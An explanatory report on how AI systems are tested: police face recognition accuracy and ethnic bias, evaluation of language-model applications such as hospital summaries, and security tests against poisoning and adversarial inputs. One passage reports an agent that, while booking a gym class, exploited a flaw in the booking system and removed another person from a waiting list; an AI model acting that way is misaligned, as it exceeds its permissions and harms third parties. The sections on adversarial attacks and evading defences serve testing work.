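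Police with a CCTV picture of an unknown suspect do something else. They compare the picture, called the probe image, with every image on a list and get back the candidates whose scores reach the threshold. Two other rates describe this search:

- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people on the list that fail to return the right person.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not on the list that return somebody anyway.

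The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives both rates for the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The last two columns of the table below apply these rates to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 searches, 400 for suspects who are on the list and 600 for suspects who are not.

| Threshold | False negative rate | False positive rate | Suspects found (of 400) | Searches returning only wrong people (of 600) |
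|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 368 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 390 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 396 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 398 | 79 |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 399 | 196 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds three more suspects, but 180 more searches return only the wrong people. Raising it to 0.90 eliminates the false positives but loses 28 suspects. Detectives on a murder case might accept the lower setting if they have time to check every candidate. That setting would be a poor choice for a shop that throws people out based on a match.

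False positives also become more likely as the list grows, because each added image is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate is f and the list holds N images, a search for somebody who is not on it returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, assuming independent comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, this probability is 0.1 per cent for a list of 1,000 images, 16 per cent for 180,000 and 63 per cent for a million.

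The laboratory searched a list of about 180,000 images, whereas the police database holds about 19 million, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. By the same formula, the false positive rate of 0.2 per cent at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to roughly 19 per cent on the full database. This estimate is crude because false matches cluster on certain faces and some software adjusts its scores to the size of the list. Still, the laboratory's false positive rates cannot be assumed to hold for the real database.

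The number of searches also matters. In a five-month trial of live facial recognition, police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which retells reports from the Guardian. That is about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces, or one for every 14 arrests. The per-face figure makes the system look much more accurate, and a civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

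### NIST's continuing evaluation

Most developers who want an independent comparison go to NIST, the US standards institute. They submit their software as a compiled library, a finished program whose workings NIST doesn't examine, and NIST runs it on images it doesn't release. In the 2019 round of list searches, the main set contained 26.6 million portrait photos of 12.3 million people. NIST also used 3.2 million webcam pictures, 200,000 side views and 2.5 million photos by journalists and amateurs. It publishes the accuracy results under the developers' names.

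The evaluation is still running. In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the list searches. According to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), the company reported first place in every mugshot scenario, including one with a list of 12 million identities, and over 40 per cent fewer errors on visa photos than its 2025 entry made. In January 2026 an Entrust algorithm ranked 178th in a one-to-one comparison of visa and border photos, up from 289th for its predecessor, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

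Keeping the images secret prevents most of the leakage that fixed test sets are prone to. But ranking first only means the other entrants did worse, so a police force can't tell from the ranking how many errors to expect on its own CCTV pictures.

A good overall score also doesn't guarantee similar results for everyone. The best-performing system of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50, according to Federation of American Scientists research cited in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by the face recognition vendor CaraComp.

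### The British tests of police software

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, designed its test to look for such differences. It used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. Photographers took custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures and ordinary camera shots, and the volunteers added selfies. The list contained about 180,000 real custody images, about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White).

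The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own custody-style picture on the list and 3,914 without it. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513. The differences appeared once it applied one:

| Group | Volunteers | False negatives at 0.90 | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.1% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 1.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
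| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 51 | 17.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 82 | 7.9% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 86 | 9.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for White volunteers, 4.0 per cent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 per cent for Black volunteers. The sample for each group is small, and the standard error for Black women is 2.6 percentage points, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

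The size of the bias depends on the threshold and on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was roughly 100 times that for White women, a gap of 10 percentage points. At 0.70, it was only about five times as high, but the gap was 57 percentage points. At 0.90, there were no false positives in any group, but the software missed 13 per cent of Black volunteers who were on the list, against 9 per cent of White and 2 per cent of Asian volunteers.

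A false positive mainly harms the person wrongly matched from the list, whom police may suspect, rather than the person in the CCTV picture. Most people wrongly matched belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also weighted its searches by police arrest numbers. Black women accounted for 1 per cent of those arrests but 9 per cent of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men accounted for 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the false candidates. The laboratory notes that the mix of people the police search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does.

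#### What the police and the Home Office did

In September 2024, more than a year before the public knew, police chiefs learned of the bias from an earlier review by the laboratory, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

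That fall is surprisingly large, because on the laboratory's photographs even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 loses only about 8 per cent of the genuine matches. Either most of the lost leads were wrong, or real police pictures score much lower than the test photographs. Probably both are true, and either would be a good reason to test on real police pictures.

The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025. It wrote that, at the police's operational setting, the software finds a person who is on the list in over 99 per cent of searches. It also wrote that the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the setting. But on the laboratory's images, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach 99 per cent, and at those thresholds the ethnic differences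 in false positives are clear.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. The police were also using version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec said that later versions had significantly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

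The police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) shows that the new algorithm made no errors on the same photographs at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a stricter threshold, where the algorithm missed 5 per cent of people overall, it missed 7.5 per cent of Black volunteers and 2.6 per cent of Asian volunteers.

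Because both products were tested on the same photographs, the comparison shows that the bias came from the Cognitec software and its settings rather than from the photographs. But a perfect score suggests that the photographs have become too easy. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the recommended settings will be based on the laboratory's evidence, but leaves later changes to the police as "a matter of operational policy". The police made such a change in 2024, when they reversed the higher threshold. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a statutory framework and an independent body with powers to enforce standards, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

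### Masks, photos and other presentation attacks

The error rates so far apply when nobody is trying to fool the camera. A person who holds up a printed photo, plays a video on a tablet or wears a silicone mask is making a presentation attack. The aim may be to avoid recognition or to pass as somebody else, for instance to get into that person's bank account. The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test a system's defences.

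The laboratory makes several kinds of fake and presents each one many times. It also has genuine users show their own faces, because a detector that rejected everyone would stop every attack. Three rates matter most:

- The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attacks that the detector takes for a genuine face.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine faces that the detector takes for an attack.
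- The impostor attack presentation accept rate is the share of impersonation attempts that get past the whole system, including the face comparison. A mask may fool the detector and still look too little like the victim to match.

The tester calculates the attack error rate separately for each kind of fake. Suppose a laboratory tries ten kinds 100 times each, and nine never work but a silicone mask works 40 times. The average rate is 4 per cent, but the mask's 40 per cent matters more, because an attacker who knows about the weakness will buy the mask.

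ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark. A supplier who advertises a test "according to" the standard tells the buyer only which method the laboratory used, so the buyer should ask for the rates, the kinds of fake and the effort that went into making them. The method also covers only what somebody shows to the camera. Attacks that bypass the camera by feeding synthetic video straight into the software require a separate test.

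### What changes outside the laboratory

The British tests of Cognitec and Idemia were technology evaluations, the biometric testing standards' term for tests that run stored images through the software. They leave out the cameras, the real list and the officers.

Camera placement matters most in live recognition, which 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using in March 2026, according to Parliament's research office, POST. A camera mounted high above a doorway often captures hats and foreheads instead of full faces. The US National Academies warn that accuracy falls sharply without standardised photography and a cooperative subject, and they want every accuracy figure to include a description of how the photos were taken. Essex Police paused its live deployments after finding possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart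 of responsible police use* (2026).

For searches of stored pictures, image quality is the more obvious gap. The photographers in the British test retook smartphone pictures that came out blurred. In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that officers had searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several people, according to Bot Mutiny. The pictures on the list can be bad too. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the custody images collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face recognition. Bad images may explain the 2% match rate, but it may also be low because some suspects weren't on the list.

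The laboratory also balanced its list by sex and ethnic group, while a list of people the police have arrested will have a different mix. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, which exposes people to false matches when they should no longer be on the list.

Finally, an officer decides what to do with the candidates. The Home Office relies on a trained operator and an investigator to review every match and look for other evidence, but the laboratory did not test this safeguard. The inspectors found that some investigators didn't know that a match is only intelligence and requires further enquiries. In a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people the police have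 questioned by mistake. A laboratory could test this step too, by giving officers lists of candidates, some of which omit the suspect, and counting how often they pick somebody from those lists.

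## Functional tests of applications built on language models

Text from a language model is harder to mark than the result of a face recognition test, where two photographs either show the same person or don't. Suppose a hospital wants to buy an assistant that searches a patient's record and writes a half-page summary for the doctor taking over the case. Two good doctors would summarise the same record differently, and both summaries could be fine. The assistant may also write a different summary of the same record each time, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The seller has licensed the model from another firm, so a testing laboratory usually can't examine the model and has to judge the product by what it does.

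Once somebody has sorted the summaries into acceptable and unacceptable ones, the tester can use the same statistics as for the scratch detector. Most of the extra work goes into the sorting.

### Why the model's benchmark score says little

The seller might prefer to cite the model's published benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, a well-known example, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, law and physics. A model that gets 90 per cent of the medical questions right evidently has a lot of medical knowledge.

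But an exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, whereas the assistant has to find a penicillin allergy in an old letter and include it in the summary. If the search software doesn't retrieve the letter, the model's knowledge of penicillin won't help. The seller may also have trained the model further on its own examples, which can weaken the model's safeguards, according to the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

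Many benchmarks are also doubtful measures of the ability they are named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The experts examined construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. A medical reasoning benchmark lacks it if a model can score well by remembering textbook sentences. The experts found weaknesses in how benchmarks defined the ability, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, so a lead of a point or two may be noise.

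Benchmark scores are still an easy way to choose which models to try, but the hospital needs test results for the assistant itself, on records like its own.

### Turning the intended use into measures

The laboratory asks the hospital's doctors what a summary is for and what it must contain. For each test record, the doctors list the facts that the next doctor needs. The tester then splits the assistant's summary into single statements, a job that another language model can do, and counts three kinds of error:

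- omissions, which are facts on the doctors' list that the summary leaves out
- invented facts, which are statements that nothing in the record supports
- retrieval errors, which are documents that the assistant needed but its search did not fetch

Suppose the doctors' list for one record has 20 facts, and the summary makes 18 statements. Fourteen of the statements match facts on the list, three are true but unimportant, and one is invented. The rate of invented facts is then 1 in 18, or 6 per cent, and the rate of omissions is 6 in 20, or 30 per cent.

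IMDA calculates completeness by dividing the number of accurate statements in the output by the number of statements in the expected output. Here that gives 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent, although the summary contains only 70 per cent of the facts the doctors wanted, because the formula also counts true but trivial statements. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) points out that some "faithfulness" metrics check whether the source supports a statement, and others only whether the source contradicts it. If the record doesn't mention smoking and the summary calls the patient a non-smoker, the statement fails the first check and passes the second.

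Averages over statements also treat every fact as equally important. The hospital therefore also needs to measure the share of summaries with at least one error that could change the patient's treatment. This share can be high even when the averages look good. If each statement has a 1 per cent chance of being seriously wrong, and errors are independent, about 18 per cent of summaries with 20 statements will contain a serious error. A limit on length is useful too, because an assistant could otherwise avoid omissions and inventions by copying out the whole record.

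#### Retrieval errors

Suppose a record contains 60 documents and the summary needs five of them. The search returns eight documents, including four of those five. Its recall is 80 per cent, and its precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, is 50 per cent. IMDA suggests improving recall first, because models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant material but can't use a document they never receive.

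Measuring the search and the model separately helps locate the fault. If the search finds the allergy letter in 95 per cent of cases, and the model mentions the allergy in 96 per cent of the cases where it has the letter, the summary will mention the allergy in only 91 per cent of cases. A tester who compares the summary only with the documents the search returned will miss the larger share of these omissions, because a summary can be faithful to an incomplete set of documents. The tester can separate the two causes by giving the model the right documents and seeing which omissions remain.

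### Building the cases and running them

Most test records should be drawn at random, as for any other application. The doctors then add difficult ones, such as a record with two different doses of the same drug, or one containing a letter about another patient with the same name. The tester reports the results for these difficult records separately.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more for higher risks. Tests of this size can reveal common faults but are too small to support strong claims. By the 3/n rule, 50 cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent.

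Testers can check whether a model invents facts by removing information it needs. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, builds questions from a set of documents, removes the relevant information one piece at a time and checks whether the model still answers. In the hospital's case, the tester could delete every mention of allergies from a record. The summary should then state that the record contains no information on allergies. It would be dangerous to state that the patient has no allergies.

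Because the output varies between runs, the tester runs each record through the whole application several times. Suppose that 200 records with five runs each produce 1,000 summaries, and 10 per cent of them contain a serious error. The precision of this estimate depends on how the errors are spread across the records. If every record has the same 10 per cent chance of going wrong on each run, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points either way, as it would be for 1,000 different records. If the same 20 records fail every time and the others never do, the repeat runs add no information, and the margin is 4.2 points. The tester should therefore calculate a failure rate for each record and work out the margin from those 200 rates.

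The two patterns also need different repairs. In the first, about 41 per cent of the records will fail at least once in five runs, and there may be nothing unusual about them. The company can make the output more consistent by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, but the assistant may then make the same mistake every time. In the second, the company can look for a common cause in 20 bad records.

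The tester also has to record the model version and all settings, since the supplier may replace the model later.

### Grading by people, rules and models

Doctors are the obvious graders, but they are slow and expensive. They also disagree, so two doctors should independently grade some of the same summaries. If their verdicts often differ, the grading instructions are probably too vague for any other grader too.

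Rule-based checks cost little to run and always give the same result on the same text, but they need output that a program can compare. Changi General Hospital in Singapore uses an application to summarise colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommend when the patient should be examined again. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe tested it on about 100 anonymised reports. The application put eight key facts from each report, such as the number of polyps, into a fixed format. A program compared these with facts that experts had established, and also checked the recommendations. The testers wrote the relevant medical guideline as a program to derive the right recommendation from the facts.

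Some recommendations were correct even though the application had got a fact wrong, because several findings can lead to the same advice. A test of the recommendations alone would have counted these cases as successes. The program's rules also did not cover some unusual cases. The hospital had to change the application's prompt slightly to get the fixed format, so SoftServe did not test exactly the application that doctors were using.

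A model grader is a language model that receives the record, the summary and written criteria, and decides whether the summary passes. It can handle free text and grade thousands of summaries overnight. But IMDA warns that these graders can give different verdicts on the same text, favour longer answers and share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. In a guest article in the pilot report, Leigh Bates of PwC sees a risk of bias when the grader and the application use the same model or model family, although PwC had not observed this in its own assessments. Asking the grader to explain its verdict makes its mistakes easier to find.

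### Checking a model grader against doctors

Suppose the hospital accepts serious errors in at most 10 per cent of summaries. A model grader checks 2,000 summaries, each from a different record, and flags 160, or 8 per cent. The margin of error is 1.2 points, so the assistant seems to have passed.

The laboratory then draws 500 of these summaries at random, and doctors grade them without seeing the model's verdicts:

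| | Model flagged | Model passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors found a serious error | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Doctors found no serious error | 9 | 441 | 450 |

The model's grades matched the doctors' on 471 summaries, or 94 per cent, but a grader that passed every summary would have matched them on 90 per cent. The model caught only 60 per cent of the bad summaries and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the good ones.

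If p is the true failure rate, s the share of bad summaries that the grader catches and f the share of good ones that it wrongly flags, then the grader will flag a share q = s·p + f·(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 10.3 per cent

The corrected failure rate is above the hospital's limit but much less certain than the original figure. The laboratory estimated s from only 50 bad summaries, and accounting for that increases the margin of error to about 3.8 points.

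Because the 500 summaries that the doctors graded are a random sample, the laboratory can use those grades to correct the model's verdicts. The doctors graded as bad 77 per cent of the summaries that the model had flagged and 4.3 per cent of those it had passed. Applying these shares to all 2,000 summaries gives an estimated failure rate of 10.1 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The doctors' grades alone would have given 10 per cent, with a margin of 2.6 points. The model's 2,000 verdicts therefore added about as much precision as another 200 grades from doctors would have. The laboratory can't say from any of these estimates that the assistant meets the limit.

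The formula with s and f is still useful when the doctors' sample is not random. If bad summaries are rare, the laboratory may give the doctors many suspicious ones. This makes the share of flagged summaries that are bad higher than in the full set, but s and f should stay roughly the same if the errors are of similar kinds. If engineers use the doctors' grades to improve the grader's instructions, they need fresh grades to measure s and f. Reusing the old grades would give the grader the same advantage as a model tested on its training data.

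### The Singapore pilot

The most detailed public account of outside firms testing such applications comes from Singapore. In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that used or sold language-model applications. About half of the participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Germany, France and the United States. Each application had to be in use or close to it, and an outside firm had to test the whole application. Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five for the public.

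Inaccuracy was the most common risk, at 15 of the 17 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use followed, at nine each. The metrics depended on the application. The testing firm Fairly compared selection rates by sex and race for a tool that screens job candidates. The testers of Changi Airport's chatbot counted how often it refused questions it should have answered. Across the applications, testers rarely used public benchmarks, except for content safety.

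Thirteen participants had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. Five mentioned confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions, and five had trouble with access to the application or with its speed. Four could not see enough of what happened inside the application, and four needed more time from experts. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, because deciding what to test and how took much of their time. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

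The AI Verify Foundation concluded from this that testers should focus on the risks that matter for the particular use, expect to build the test data, test intermediate steps as well as the final output, and use model graders only with careful design and human checks. About 14 of the projects used a model grader, and about as many used human reviewers.

This is good evidence of how testing firms work and the obstacles they face. It doesn't show how often the applications failed or whether the tests found the important faults, because the organisers did not ask for the test results. The organisers also hoped to help create a market for outside testing, so their enthusiasm for it is to be expected.

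A tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts to have a 99.99 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure when the failure rate is 0.01 per cent. A guest article in the report, by the testing firm Guardrails AI, wrongly gives the number as about 10,000, and IMDA repeats this figure in its kit. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing a failure is only 63 per cent.

### Guidance and schemes in 2026

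The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025. In AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, companies choose a tester through commercial discussions, finish the tests and a case study within three months, and have the study published. The foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) counts 30 tested applications, which probably include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses.

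IMDA's kit, which drew on the pilot, reached version 1.0 in January 2026. It covers inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. It sets no universal pass mark, but recommends absolute limits for failures that could cause severe or irreversible harm. For the hospital's assistant, mixing up two patients would be a good candidate for such a limit. Under the kit, companies should set thresholds before testing, but may relax one afterwards if they document a good reason, such as another safeguard that catches the failures. A provider of a high-risk system in the EU should be careful about relaxing thresholds, because Article 9 of the AI Act requires them to be defined in advance.

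In October 2026 IMDA added a kit for agents, which are applications that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to book a gym class in Australia. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who only checked whether the user got a place could have counted this as a success. The new kit therefore also covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses and whether it stays within its permissions. If the hospital's assistant could order blood tests, the laboratory would have to read its activity log as well as its summaries.

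On the same day, the foundation named AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan as the first five firms in its accreditation scheme for testers. All five or their parent firms had taken part in the pilot. The accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

NIST has tried including ordinary users in its tests of AI applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot evaluation of seven applications from five organisations. The pilot combined model testing, red teaming (in which people try to provoke failures) and field testing. The evaluators annotated the conversations and gave the testers questionnaires. A field test could show, for instance, whether doctors notice an invented fact before they act on it, which graders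 cannot measure from the summaries alone.

Other official guidance concentrates on models. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations of models, from planning the test to finding faults in the evaluation code. NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks for language models. Both are useful to a laboratory that builds a model grader, but the hospital's document search and screens need separate tests.

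In April 2026, IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed international standard for testing generative AI. It is meant to cover benchmarking and red teaming and to make results easier to reproduce and compare. Participants in the Singapore pilot had asked for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. Without such a standard, two competent laboratories could give the hospital different failure rates for the same assistant because they defined a serious error differently.

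## Security tests of trained models: manipulated inputs, poisoned data and leaks

The tests described so far use random cases because customers want to know how often an application fails in ordinary use, but attackers look for cases that make it fail. Suppose a car maker uses the scratch detector on parts from a supplier, lets the supplier take the photographs, and pays only for parts that the detector accepts. In ordinary use, the detector misses one scratched part in 20. If the supplier finds a way to alter photographs so that scratches go unnoticed, it can do so for every scratched part, and the detector may then miss nearly all of them. A test on thousands of genuine photographs would not reveal this, because none of them contains the alteration.

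Adding random noise to the test photographs doesn't help much either, because a model can cope with almost every small change to a picture and still fail on the one an attacker has calculated. A security tester therefore has to search for the worst case, with a stated amount of knowledge, skill and time, and record the worst result found. Random sampling is still useful for choosing which photographs to attack, because the results show how many typical parts are vulnerable.

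### The attacks that Article 15(5) names

The table below takes its attack classes from the European Commission's edition of Article 15(5). The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the Act does little to explain them. Two other documents help explain them: a non-binding guide by Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), and prEN 18282, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

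The Act gives no pass marks, so those in the table are invented examples for the scratch detector.

| Attack class | What the attacker controls | What the tester measures | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Some of the training data | Extra errors after training on planted records, and how many of these the provider's checks catch | With 1% planted records, no supplier's miss rate rises by more than one point |
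| Model poisoning | A pre-trained component or a model update | How many tampered components the provider's checks let through | None of 60 |
| Evasion | The input to the finished model | Share of cases still correct under attack | At least 80% within a stated limit on changes |
| Confidentiality attacks | The queries sent to the model | Training records identified, or how closely a copy matches the model | Confident guesses about who is in the training data are right at most 60% of the time |
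| Model flaws | The use of a defect that already exists | What an attacker gains from the defect | In ten days, testers find no way to get scratched parts accepted |

AESIA also describes attacks that the Act doesn't name, such as overloading a system or inferring its secrets from its power consumption, and warns that its list is not exhaustive.

### Evasion: searching for the worst small change

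Evasion has the best-developed tests. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the attacker's task as a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original photograph, y the right answer and f the model. The attacker adds a change δ to the photograph to make the loss L, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, as large as possible. The constraint limits the size of the change to ε. If the model gives a wrong answer for x + δ, the altered photograph is an adversarial example.

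There are several ways to measure the size of the change. If an attacker changes two colour values in a picture, one by three steps and the other by four, the three usual measures give different results:

- L1 adds up the changes, which gives 7.
- L2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 5.
- L∞ counts only the largest change, which gives 4.

For images, testers often use the L∞ norm with a limit of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight steps, or about 3 per cent of the range, which people hardly notice.

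This budget makes sense if somebody at the car maker looks at the photographs. If nobody does, the supplier can paint over the scratch in an image editor, and a test limited to invisible changes is far too lenient. Other kinds of data need other distance measures, such as the number of changed words in a CV. The tester should therefore first establish what an attacker could do, then choose the distance measure and the budget.

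Suppose the detector classifies 940 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the tester finds a successful change for 376 of those 940. The attack success rate is 40 per cent. The robust accuracy, the share of all 1,000 photographs that the detector still classifies correctly under attack, is 56.4 per cent. A report should give both figures, because a model that classifies few photographs correctly can still have a low attack success rate on those few.

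#### Testing with and without access to the model

In a white-box test, the tester has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to the input would increase the loss fastest. In a black-box test, the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. The two main options are then to adjust a picture step by step according to the answers, or to build a similar model, attack it and try the results on the real product. Schweighofer and colleagues write that perhaps the most surprising fact about adversarial examples is how well they carry over between models for the same data. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, a technical report by the standards organisation ETSI, lists a group of test techniques that require no knowledge of the model.

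A black-box test shows more realistically what the supplier could do today, but its result depends on how many queries the tester may send. A white-box test usually comes closer to the worst case, and its result still applies if somebody steals the model. The laboratory should do both if the provider allows it.

#### What an attack test can prove

An attack test gives only an upper bound on robustness. If an attack leaves the detector with 56.4 per cent of its answers right, the true worst-case figure can't be higher, but a better attack might push it lower. Failing such a test is therefore conclusive, while passing means only that the product withstood the attacks this tester tried.

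*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how attackers evaded ten proposed detectors of adversarial examples, then broke seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference, and later all thirteen in another group. The seven had mostly worked by hiding the gradient that attack software follows, without removing the underlying weaknesses. Testers concluded that they must attack a defence with full knowledge of how it works and adapt their strategy to it, as *TriShieldRAG* (2026) explains. A laboratory that only runs a standard attack tool against a product with its own unusual defence has therefore not tested the product properly.

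The main defence to survive such tests is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 hardened models from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses a fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, the best model reached a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent at a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the best model reached 62.12 per cent at half that budget. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the current record may be somewhat higher.

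Hardening also makes models less accurate when nobody attacks them. Bunzel's hardened models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. A loss of that size would take a detector with 94 per cent accuracy below a functional requirement of 90 per cent. The laboratory should therefore run the functional and security tests on the same version of the product. Otherwise, a provider could submit an accurate version for the functional test and a hardened version for the security test.

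Robust accuracy is an average, so it can hide especially weak spots. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) mislabelled 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, choosing ones they expected to be easy to attack. They trained a model on the data with a standard hardening method. An ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82 per cent of the pictures that the model classified correctly. Among the mislabelled pictures whose wrong label the model had learned, a change within the same size limit made the model give the correct label in 91.10 per cent of cases.

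The comparison is a little unfair, since it may be easier to restore a picture's true class than to make the model misclassify it. It also doesn't show how many real pictures would change class as easily. But it is a good reason for a tester to report the smallest successful change for each case and look closely at the cases where that change is smallest.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomised smoothing is the most widely used technique for large models. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the guarantee on which later work builds.

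The smoothed detector makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise to each. The original model classifies all the copies, and the smoothed detector returns the most common answer. Suppose that the top answer has a probability of at least p_A, and the runner-up at most p_B. The smoothed detector then gives the same answer for every change whose L2 size is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

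where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With only two possible answers, such as "scratched" and "fine", this simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof works because a small change to the photograph shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which model would lose the most votes from this shift. For that model, the probability of the top answer falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). The answer cannot change as long as this probability stays above one half.

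#### A worked radius

Suppose the noise strength is 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The tester makes 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph, and the model calls 9,100 of them scratched. The tester can then be 99.9 per cent confident that the true probability of that answer is at least 90 per cent. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change a single colour value by 163 of its 255 steps, or 1,000 values by about five steps each, and the answer would still be "scratched". A change half as large could reduce the probability of that answer to 74 per cent at worst.

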